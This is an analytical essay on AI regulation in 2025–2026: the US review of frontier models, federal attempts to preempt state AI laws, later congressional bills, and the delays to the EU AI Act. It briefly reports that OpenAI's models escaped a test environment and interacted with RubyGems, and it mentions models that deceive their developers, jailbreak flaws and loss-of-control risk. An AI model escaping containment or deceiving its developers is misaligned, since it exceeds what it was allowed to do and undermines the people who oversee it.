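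The list of withheld records includes the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July, and 28 messages to AI companies, sent between 25 June and 17 September, that name the partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The government was therefore approving partners five weeks before it had a finished framework, and it did so repeatedly over the summer, so the review is operating in practice, whatever its written terms are. The government cited a draft executive order from 24 May, which it also withheld, as the legal authority for the process.

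Secrecy gives developers unequal information. The large companies have seen the rules and can estimate how much the review will burden them. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, were largely left out of the preview. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in June that a classified threshold would let the government widen or narrow the review without telling the public. A small company close to the NSA's threshold may not know it, and has to estimate its constraints mostly by guessing what officials intend.

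Those intentions are not easy to judge either. Starks (2026), in *National cyber director*, reported that on 1 October the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, whose office holds the framework, warned against overregulating AI and called for closer work with industry.

### Does killing mild rules bring harsher ones?

Five days after the cancelled signing, Frazier and Rozenshtein argued that opponents of the May order had acted against their own interests. They considered the order about as mild as a federal measure could be. Without it, they argued, the government would still seek access to models, but case by case and through back channels. When an AI system caused a serious cyberattack, the White House would have no process ready and would improvise under intense political pressure. They saw a choice between careful rules now and "indiscriminate and panicked" ones later. Frazier had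 a stake in the argument because he had earlier proposed a similar review period.

The letter to Anthropic, which came seventeen days after their article, was sudden, sweeping and aimed at a single company, much as they had predicted. But it's weak evidence that the delay was to blame, because Trump had already signed the mild order before the letter came. Signing it on 21 May would not have helped much either, because the framework would not have been due until 20 July, more than five weeks after the letter.

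The January 2025 revocation is a more plausible cause. If Commerce had finished its reporting rule, the government would have had two years' practice judging developers' test results, including those on hacking. It might then have had an agreed way to decide how serious a jailbreak was. But CAISI was already testing leading models, and Anthropic said the government knew of the flaws before Fable 5 came out. The government may have lacked an agreed standard for acting on what it knew, and Biden's order had not supplied one.

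Sacks and his allies feared instead that a mild rule would lead to a harsh one. Once a voluntary review has given the government a test, a threshold, a list of covered models and a staff, making it compulsory takes one more signature. Frazier and Rozenshtein concede that this can happen, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) told clients to treat the June order as a possible first step towards a broader federal framework. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) went further, reporting that the administration had moved to create the licensing regime it had disclaimed.

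Yet the licence requirement came from export control law, not the voluntary review, and the government had that power before the order. Blocking the order therefore could not have protected Anthropic. The staged release two weeks later supports the fear somewhat better, since a company delayed wide access at the government's request under a scheme that was still being designed. Even then, the letter probably did more than the order to make the request hard to refuse.

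The events of 2026 fit the simpler explanation that alarming capabilities and incidents lead to intervention whether or not a mild rule is in place. Both arguments instead treat the first rule as the main cause of the later one. A mild rule might still make the intervention more orderly. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for something similar. He wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models based on outside assessments, with protection against political favouritism.

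### How long the constraint stayed low

The revocation led developers to expect less federal action on hacking, but only until the next alarm. The relief lasted about sixteen months, and what replaced the reports required under Biden's order could cost a developer much more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the reports would have cost $2 million a year, and that there is now a 5% chance each year that the government blocks a developer's newest model, at a cost of $200 million. The expected cost of a block is then $10 million a year, five times that of the reports.

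A higher expected cost doesn't necessarily produce more restraint, because a threat that depends on officials' discretion can be highly credible and still give developers a weak incentive for safety. A developer that believes Sacks's account of the letter should value better safeguards at up to $5 million a year if they would halve the chance of a block. If it instead believes the administration was punishing Anthropic over the Pentagon dispute, safeguards offer little protection and the money is better spent on good relations with the White House.

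The fall in credibility has lasted longer for the other dangers in Biden's order. No federal rule has restored the mandatory reports on tests for biological weapons risks and self-replication, on the security of model weights, or on large computing clusters. The June order's threshold measures only hacking ability, so a model dangerous in some other way might not qualify for review. CAISI can test for other dangers, but only if developers agree. An alarm about biology might bring a response as abrupt as the one to Mythos, but federal policy gives a developer planning its safeguards today less reason to prepare for that than it did in 2024.

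California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same computing threshold as Biden's order and fill part of the gap left by its revocation. Developers could not be sure those laws would last, because Trump had signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025.

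## The attempt to block state AI laws

Trump's December 2025 order was the third attempt in a year to stop states from regulating AI, after two had failed in Congress. When the first attempt began in May 2025, no state had a law on frontier models. SB 53 and the RAISE Act were still bills, so for frontier developers the attempt would have blocked future state rules rather than existing ones. By the second attempt, in November, California had enacted SB 53.

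### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans put the moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill, a tax and spending package that the House passed in May 2025. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws aimed specifically at AI, but not laws that apply to everyone. The text offered no federal rules in exchange, so it would have replaced state AI laws with "essentially nothing" (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*).

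The sponsors used a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes. But the Byrd rule lets senators strike any provision of a budget bill that has little to do with federal spending or revenue. A ban on state AI laws looked vulnerable to this rule, as Transformer reported at the time, so the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, turned the ban into a condition for receiving federal money.

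The money came from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which extends internet connections to places that lack them. Accounts differ on how much of it states could have lost. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* links the condition to $500 million of new funds. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium* (2025) links it to the whole $42.45 billion programme. Divided evenly among 50 states, that is $10 million or about $850 million each. A state might well have given up $10 million to keep its AI laws, but probably not $850 million.

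The broadband condition helped the proposal comply with the Byrd rule but created new opponents. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans valued the AI laws their own states had passed, and some disliked putting popular internet grants at risk. Inside Privacy counts 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among those who objected.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried that the moratorium would block state laws on child safety and privacy. She agreed with Cruz on a five-year version that exempted certain state laws, then abandoned the deal. She and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, proposed removing the moratorium, and early on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so.

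Preemption had a better chance than that count suggests. Once the deal had collapsed, senators who favoured a moratorium gained nothing by voting to keep one, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Less than a day earlier, the five-year version had seemed likely to survive. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* acknowledges that its writer had reacted to the deal by complaining that AI safety advocates lost every major policy fight. If close observers could misjudge the outcome that badly, developers had little basis for a firm forecast either.

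The moratorium was the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Their support suggests that they expected state laws to burden them, but it doesn't show whether they expected the moratorium to pass.

### The defence bill and the December order

Later in July 2025, the White House published an AI Action Plan that proposed taking broadband money away from states with burdensome AI laws. Nothing had come of the proposal by November. That month, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to add a ban on enforcing state AI laws to the annual defence bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so a clause in it can become law without a separate vote.

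Trump backed the idea on social media and called for "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, called it a poison pill. Congress left preemption out of the defence bill as well, so the administration ended 2025 with two defeats there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

The order Trump signed on 11 December set up the Justice Department's task force, directed the Commerce Department to list problematic state laws, and threatened broadband funds and other grants. It targeted any state law more than "minimally burdensome" to AI companies, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story. The White House said it would leave alone state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children. That exemption addressed much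 of what Blackburn had objected to in the summer.

### What the order can do in law

Because the order can't override state law, a developer that stopped publishing its safety framework would still have risked a fine in California.

The task force can sue, but it has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute. It might argue that the law burdens trade between states too heavily, or that it violates the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak. A conflict with the president's policy is not enough. The state can enforce the law until a judge rules against it.

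The funding threat has a similar weakness. Congress can attach conditions to grants, but the Supreme Court requires them to be clear enough that a state knows what it is accepting. Congress created BEAD in 2021 without mentioning AI laws, and in July 2025 the Senate rejected a condition much like the one in the order. A state that lost its money would have a good case, but it might wait years to get the money back, so a legally doubtful threat can still work on a state with a tight budget.

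The administration also looked to agencies, including the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone and broadcasting companies. Broadband Breakfast reports that a group of attorneys general, including two Republicans, opposed the commission's efforts to preempt state AI laws. The commission would need to find authority over AI developers in statutes that Congress wrote for communications networks.

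Six months after the order, ABC News found no sign that the White House had taken a state to court over its AI law or withheld any money. The Justice Department did join a lawsuit against Colorado, but xAI, a private company, had brought it. The administration had therefore given states little reason to believe the order's threat.

### How state legislators responded

The dates give little support to the idea that a preemption bid makes state legislators either hold back or hurry. They could hold back because Congress may soon cancel whatever they pass, or hurry because Congress may find it harder to cancel laws that companies already follow.

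| Date | Federal attempts | State laws on frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Senate considers the moratorium | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act |
| July 2025 | Senate removes the moratorium | California's SB 53 becomes a frontier bill |
| September 2025 | | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| December 2025 | Trump signs the order | Hochul signs the RAISE Act after securing cuts |
| June 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan release their draft | Illinois's bill awaits the governor's signature |
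| October 2026 | | Three states have frontier laws |

New York's legislature passed its bill while the moratorium was before the Senate. After the December order, Illinois went further, requiring developers to hire an independent auditor to check that they follow their own policies. Legislators of both parties supported the Illinois bill almost unanimously. Its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed the order, telling the Associated Press that Illinois was "pretty independent".

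Broader counts also suggest that states kept legislating, but they are less reliable. In July 2025 Reason put the number of state AI laws at nearly 100, with almost 1,000 more bills pending. Four months later, Quinlan wrote of hundreds of laws enacted over several years. These totals depend on what each source includes, so it's safer to compare figures from one source. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that tracks this legislation, told the Associated Press that states had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. But introducing a bill takes a legislator almost no effort. The rise from no frontier laws to three is stronger evidence that the preemption attempts did not stop states.

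The federal attempts to block state AI laws may still have made those laws milder. Transformer covered the signing of the December order and Hochul's cuts to the RAISE Act in the same weekly issue, and a governor worried about federal money might well prefer a weaker bill. But the trend towards milder bills began before the order. In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that bills in California, New York and Michigan had moved away from liability and towards transparency, and attributed the shift partly to the controversy over SB 1047. ABC News credits governors, not Trump, with pushing legislators towards narrower bills.

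Evidence that legislators hurried is just as thin. The text of SB 53 followed the report by Newsom's experts, and New York was working on its bill before the moratorium reached the Senate. Legislators probably did much the same as they would have done anyway. Even if they expected Congress to act, they had a good reason to continue, because their laws could become the model for a federal one. Bullock notes that some transparency provisions in the June 2026 draft copy SB 53 almost word for word.

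### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado is the state most likely to have backed down. Governor Jared Polis signed its AI Act in May 2024. The act would have required companies that built or used AI for important decisions, such as hiring or lending, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which is unfair treatment by an AI system because of traits such as race or sex. The duties were to start on 1 February 2026, but in a special session in August 2025, legislators failed to agree on a revision and moved the date to 30 June 2026.

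Trump's December order criticized state regulation and cited Colorado's law as an example. xAI then sued to block the law, and the Justice Department sided with xAI. In May 2026, before the Act's new start date, the legislature reportedly replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions that starts in January 2027. If so, a challenge to the original Act would be largely moot.

Colorado would probably have softened the law even without the federal threat, although perhaps not as soon or as far. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the Act and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect. The first postponement came after the moratorium had failed and almost four months before the order. The order and the lawsuit may well have added pressure in 2026.

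A company that prepared for February 2026 would have spent money early on duties that changed before they applied. That company has reason to wait the next time Colorado sets a date. This matters less for frontier developers' work on catastrophic risk, since the Act dealt with decisions about individuals. It also concerns Colorado's legislators more than Congress, because the state legislature moved the deadline.

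### Whether developers waited

A veto leaves a developer with no rule to comply with, but a state law remains law while Congress considers preempting it. The developer can put off complying until it knows whether the law will survive. Whether waiting is attractive depends on how much more it would cost to comply in a hurry later.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer could set up an audit programme now for $4 million or rush it in six months for $5 million. If there is a 30% chance that Congress will override the law before then, waiting has an expected cost of 0.7 × $5 million, or $3.5 million, so the developer waits. Any chance above 20% would be enough. The safeguard in the first example cost $20 million in advance or $60 million in a hurry, so the chance of preemption would have to exceed two-thirds to make waiting cheaper. Preemption bids should therefore delay audits and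 paperwork at a much lower chance of success than they would need to delay large security projects.

Direct evidence of such waiting is hard to find, and a company that did wait would have little reason to announce it. SB 53 provides a partial test because it took effect three weeks after Trump signed the order. xAI opposed state rules strongly enough to sue Colorado, yet it published a safety framework under SB 53. Bullock calls the document "barebones" and says it describes xAI's practices only in general terms.

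So the order did not lead even xAI to ignore California's SB 53. The company may have kept its framework short because it expected Congress to override the law, but the law allows a short framework anyway. Illinois's audit requirement would be a better test, since an audit costs more and is easy to put off. It would still be an imperfect test, because the largest developers have also promised the White House they will hire auditors.

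### A block on state laws with federal duties attached

Representative Jay Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and spent months looking for a Democrat to co-sponsor a new preemption bill. Lori Trahan agreed after the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos. Their June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, would have placed a three-year block on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Unlike the moratorium, it would also have imposed federal duties.

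The draft would have required developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents, and let licensed outside organizations assess their safeguards. Roll Call gives the maximum penalty as $1 million a day. State attorneys general would have shared enforcement, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The draft would also have raised the annual budget of CAISI, the federal testing centre, from $15 million to $100 million.

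The draft went further than the state laws in one respect. Its definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. California's definition allowed OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face to go unreported because nobody was hurt, so the federal definition might have covered it. But the federal definition left out models that deceive their developers, which SB 53 covers.

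A federal floor, a national minimum that states may exceed, raises the constraint a developer expects, while a moratorium on state laws with no federal duties lowers it. The June draft combined federal duties with a block on stricter state rules, so its effect depends on what a developer thinks states would otherwise do. In a hypothetical example, existing state laws cost a developer $5 million, and the developer sees a 20% chance of a stricter state law that would add $50 million. Federal duties would cost $20 million and cover everything the existing state laws require. With those duties in place, a stricter state law would add only $35 million. All these costs allow for imperfect enforcement.

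| Cost in $ million | Existing state laws | Possible stricter state law | Federal duties | Expected constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No federal law | 5 | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| Bare moratorium | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Federal duties, stricter state laws blocked | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Federal floor, stricter state laws allowed | 0 | 7 | 20 | 27 |

In this example, the draft raises the developer's expected constraint from $15 million to $20 million. If the developer puts the chance of a stricter state law above 30%, the draft lowers the expected constraint. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn a floor into a ceiling. His objection is strongest if states were about to go well beyond SB 53, and Illinois had just taken a step in that direction.

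The draft also gave developers less reason than the moratorium had to delay preparing for state laws. A developer expecting the moratorium could hope that this work would become unnecessary. But the draft borrowed so much from SB 53 that a company that had prepared for California's law would already have done much of what the draft required.

Bullock thought the federal half of the draft was the best framework anyone had proposed, but he judged the bill as a whole harmful as written. He would have accepted federal rules that replaced only state rules on the same subject. But no existing preemption statute uses the draft's phrase "specifically regulating", and he expected courts to read it more broadly than that. Trahan's own office said the draft would also remove a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Bullock also found the auditing rules unclear,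 since a developer might hire an auditor, hand over its records and then ignore the advice.

The co-chairs of a House commission on AI, including the Democrat Ted Lieu, quickly opposed the draft, saying it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", Tech Policy Press reported. Trahan and Obernolte narrowed the block on state laws after seven weeks of feedback, according to a statement carried by Capitol Releases. In July they introduced the safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act.

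This version prevented states from adding duties only on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reports. That was close to the trade Bullock had wanted. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) also describes how the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, and the developer could demand a hearing where the government would have to justify the order. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

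Under the bill, federal officials could have restricted a frontier model on those grounds only through this procedure. If the bill had been law in June, Commerce might have had to use the procedure against Anthropic instead of sending a letter about export controls, although it could have argued that it was acting on different grounds. The bill would have made federal intervention less arbitrary and given developers more reason to invest in safeguards than in political connections.

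### The midterms and the bills that followed

Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that by October many Democrats still considered the FRONTIER Act unacceptable because of its preemption clause. Some also feared that Republicans would push a bill through between the election and January. In September, Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Florida, meanwhile, was trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards.

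The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms. *The Trump obliteration* (Allen, 2026) put their likely Senate majority at 55 seats. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) said they might reach 56, four short of the 60 votes most bills need. It predicted a strong frontier AI law in early 2027, with mandatory testing and narrower preemption.

Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service, and by 4 December the revised bill no longer overrode stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined it. Senator Adam Schiff and a House group that includes one Republican, Celeste Maloy, put forward two stronger proposals in the same period. Hashim and colleagues compare all three proposals.

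| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act (Schiff) | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal safety standards | None that bind developers | Approval required before release | Models must meet government standards |
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Republican sponsor | None | None | One |

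The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against outsiders. CAISI could require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep humans in control of research. Hashim and colleagues think this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. No state law goes nearly that far, and the bill would still let states set stricter rules.

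Over eighteen months, the leading proposals in Congress went from a ten-year ban on state AI laws with no federal duties to strict federal duties with no such ban. A developer that had treated preemption as settled in June 2025 would have had to raise its cost estimates sharply.

The size of the increase is less clear, because the bills are still unlikely to pass in time or to get the president's signature. Bills from the old Congress expire in January, so the sponsors will have to introduce them again. Most of the SAFE AI Act's duties would begin 18 months after enactment, so if Trump signed it in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028, two months before a presidential election. The power to halt a dangerous model would apply almost at once.

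Trump could also refuse to sign, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even on Hashim's highest estimates, of 56 Democratic senators and 261 Democratic representatives, the Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House. Hashim thinks the defeat may make Trump more willing to sign, but he wrote that the morning after the election and conceded that nothing is certain with Trump.

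Republicans may again demand preemption in exchange for those votes. Adam Thierer, a critic of state AI laws, argued in October that there would be no compromise unless Cantwell, who is set to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, got serious about overriding them. Hashim had predicted narrower preemption rather than none at all. Developers now have to take federal duties more seriously than at any time since 2023, but they can't yet assume that the stricter state laws will survive the negotiations.

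## The delays to the EU AI Act

American developers spent 2025 and 2026 unsure whether frontier rules would become law. The EU AI Act had been in force since 1 August 2024, but companies did not know whether its duties would take effect on schedule. Six days before the main duties on high-risk systems were due to begin, an amending law postponed them by sixteen months. Those duties fall mostly on companies that sell or use AI for particular purposes, while frontier developers fall mainly under a separate part of the Act.

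### Two sets of duties

The high-risk rules regulate uses of AI. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, has to manage the software's risks, check its training data, keep logs and make sure a person can oversee the results. The Act applies these rules first to stand-alone systems in the areas it lists, and later to AI built into regulated products, such as lifts.

The general-purpose rules apply to models regardless of how customers use them. Under guidelines from the European Commission, the EU's executive, they cover models that can generate language and took more than 10^23 computing operations to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Providers must document these models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

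Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control among these risks. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

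| Duty or power | Original application date | After the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain AI practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, with two new bans from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
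| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Of the dates that moved, only the one for marking AI-generated content directly affects most frontier developers, and it moved by four months.

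### From a public refusal to a postponement

In early July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause on both the high-risk duties and the general-purpose duties due to start a month later. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied that there would be no pause and no grace period.

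His superiors had been less definite. In June, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had declined to rule out postponing parts of the Act if technical standards were late. A company that had listened to both could have concluded that the deadline for general-purpose models would probably hold but the one for high-risk systems might not.

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed a postponement on 19 November 2025. The first version had no fixed start date. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the duties would apply to stand-alone systems six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and to AI in regulated products after twelve months. If the confirmation never came, the duties would start on backstop dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Parliament and the member states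 dropped the conditional start and made the backstops the fixed dates.

A floating start date, tied to the completion of technical standards, would have given companies an incentive to delay the standards. Their employees sit on the committees that write them, and slow work there could have given the companies more time to comply with the Act. Fixed dates remove that incentive, but if the standards are late again, the rules would apply before the standards are ready.

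Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The member states' ministers adopted it on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

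In the Council of the EU's press release *Artificial Intelligence*, ministers promised "greater legal certainty". Companies had lacked it for eight months, while the law set one compliance date and the Commission was asking legislators for another. A company that stopped preparing in November was relying on Parliament and 27 governments to approve the change in time.

### Could the old date have held?

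Supporters of the delay had a good practical argument. The Act states many requirements in general terms. For example, a high-risk system must be accurate enough for its purpose, and its training data must be sufficiently representative. Harmonised standards turn such phrases into tests a company can run, and a company that meets the standards is presumed to comply with the law. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, described delays in publishing these standards and in choosing the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

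Member states had until 2 August 2025 to notify the Commission of a single point of contact, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

The template for one required assessment was also unfinished. Certain users of high-risk systems, such as public bodies and banks that score credit, must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they start using the systems. The Commission is taking comments on a draft template for this assessment until 15 January 2027, according to the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Under the old timetable, the duty would have started five months before the comment period closes.

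These gaps also mean that the postponement removed less than sixteen months of effective regulation. In a country with no working authority, a company that ignored the rules in August 2026 would have faced little risk of a fine even without the postponement.

But late guidance did not force the EU to postpone. The code of practice for general-purpose models was also late. It was due on 2 May 2025 and came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began, but the EU kept the start date. Companies could accept this because the Commission could not fine them for another year.

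Legislators could have treated high-risk systems in the same way, starting the duties in August 2026 but delaying the fines until the standards were ready. Companies that had prepared would then have been ahead of their rivals, who would have been legally required to catch up.

Critics of the delay can point out that companies asked for more time, the Commission publicly refused, and less than five months later it proposed to give them more time. A company can conclude from this that asking is worthwhile, even without knowing why the Commission changed its mind. If the models discussed earlier are right about reputation, the delay should mainly damage the credibility of the Commission's other deadlines.

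Lobbying alone doesn't explain the delay well, because the same companies also asked for a pause in the general-purpose duties, which bind some of the world's richest companies, and did not get one. That may be because those duties were already in force by November 2025, and suspending a duty is harder than postponing one. The next deadline will be a better test. If the standards are ready by mid-2027 and the EU still moves the date, missing standards will no longer be a convincing explanation for the first delay.

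Evidence about companies' readiness is weaker than the evidence about governments. The law firm Cuatrecasas wrote in *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* that businesses had viewed the August date with concern because standards and guidelines were lacking. However, lawyers hear mostly from worried clients, and a company that wants a delay has reason to sound unprepared. A survey paid for by a trade association or a seller of compliance software would have much the same weakness. To show that the November proposal made companies stop work, a survey would have to ask the same companies, before and after the proposal, what they had spent and finished rather than whether they felt ready.

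### What it cost to prepare early

A company that needed a year to get its hiring software ready for August 2026 had to start in August 2025, a month after the Commission had ruled out a pause. The company was more than three months into the work when the Commission proposed the delay. By the time negotiators agreed on it, the company had been working for nine months and had probably spent most of the money.

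Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company spends €1 million preparing for the original deadline. If the EU then delays the deadline, the company must spend another €0.3 million redoing part of the work once the standards appear. A rival that waits faces costs of €1.5 million if the deadline holds, because it must hurry and loses some sales. If the deadline is delayed, the rival can work from finished standards and spends only €0.8 million.

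| Cost in € million | Date holds | Date moves |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare early | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Wait | 1.5 | 0.8 |

At these costs, preparing is cheaper on average than waiting as long as the chance of a postponement is below 50%. A company that put the chance at 20% in the summer of 2025 expected to pay €1.06 million if it prepared and €1.36 million if it waited, so it prepared. Because it believed the Commission, it has now spent €0.5 million more than its rival.

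If the same company now sees a 60% chance that the December 2027 deadline will also be delayed, preparing has an expected cost of €1.18 million and waiting €1.08 million, so it waits. If many companies reason this way, the new deadline will have the time-inconsistency problem described earlier.

The gap between the two companies can be wider than in the example because, according to Orrick, stand-alone systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt. The original Act had a similar exemption with a cut-off in August 2026. Now a rival can launch in March 2027 without preparing to comply and have no duties under these rules until someone substantially modifies the product. If the product changes little, the rival may avoid the whole cost of compliance for years.

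A company that prepared early still gets some value from the money it spent. Better records and testing help it defend against a discrimination claim, and cautious customers may prefer a supplier that can already meet the rules. But it planned on its rivals bearing the same cost at the same time, and they won't do so for at least sixteen months.

This penalty falls mainly on companies that build or use AI for hiring, lending and similar purposes. The August 2025 deadline for frontier developers was not delayed. A developer that prepared its models for that date may still have spent more than a rival that ignored the rules during the year without fines, but that year was part of the original timetable, so the developer could plan for it.

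The postponement affects frontier developers indirectly, through their customers. A bank that builds a credit-scoring system on someone else's model will want documentation and test results from the model's provider, but can now ask for them later. The effect is probably small, because the general-purpose rules already require providers to give certain information to companies that build on their models.

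### The code of practice and the new bans

The code of practice has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign and follow the code have a recognised way to show that they meet their duties under the Act, while those that don't sign must show this by other means. Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission had also indicated that non-signatories could expect more scrutiny.

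According to CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect*, Google and OpenAI agreed in 2025 to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, while Meta refused, saying that the rules stifle innovation. Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral also signed, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Mistral signed in the same month that it asked for a two-year pause, so a request for delay doesn't show that a company has stopped preparing. Meta's refusal isn't evidence that it expected to escape the law, which applies whether or not a company signs.

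Soares (2026) explains in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed under the code to reassess risks after serious incidents, report cyber incidents and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. If the November proposal had convinced developers that the whole Act was negotiable, some of them might have left the code. The European Commission stated in its guidance on the start of enforcement that most relevant providers had signed the code and were implementing it. However, the Commission has an interest in describing its code as a success, and "implementing" can cover a wide range of behaviour.

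Compliance has clearly failed at least once. In May 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. OpenAI had signed the code and the Act required it to file a report, but according to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that the company did not file one. OpenAI may have given the report low priority because nobody could yet fine it, or it may have misjudged what it had to report, so the postponement, which negotiators agreed in the same month, is not necessarily the cause.

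The amendment also added obligations for some frontier developers. It bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026. Agence Europe connects the ban on non-consensual intimate images to a scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot. The maximum fine for breaking a ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

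The law that gave sellers of hiring software sixteen more months to comply also imposed a new ban on developers of image generators. The ban covers sexual images of real people and applies from about four months after the law took effect. No technical standard was needed to justify it, and few politicians wanted to defend such images.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. It can demand information, test a model, and order a company to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

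The Commission wrote that, in one important way, nothing would change in August. Its first tool of choice would be "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, and it would use formal powers only if those dialogues proved insufficient.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler calls the earlier supervision very cooperative and thinks the Office now expects companies to have used the year to prepare. He is well placed to know because his firm represents general-purpose AI providers before the EU, but it also sells compliance services.

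More than 30 providers reportedly received a request. Virkkunen said that some developers did not receive one because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026). The lack of a request therefore did not mean that the Commission had overlooked a developer.

On 11 September Regnier, the spokesman who had ruled out a pause the year before, responded to a question about OpenAI's incidents by saying that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents. "Fully enforced" was an overstatement, since the Commission had only sent some questions at that point.

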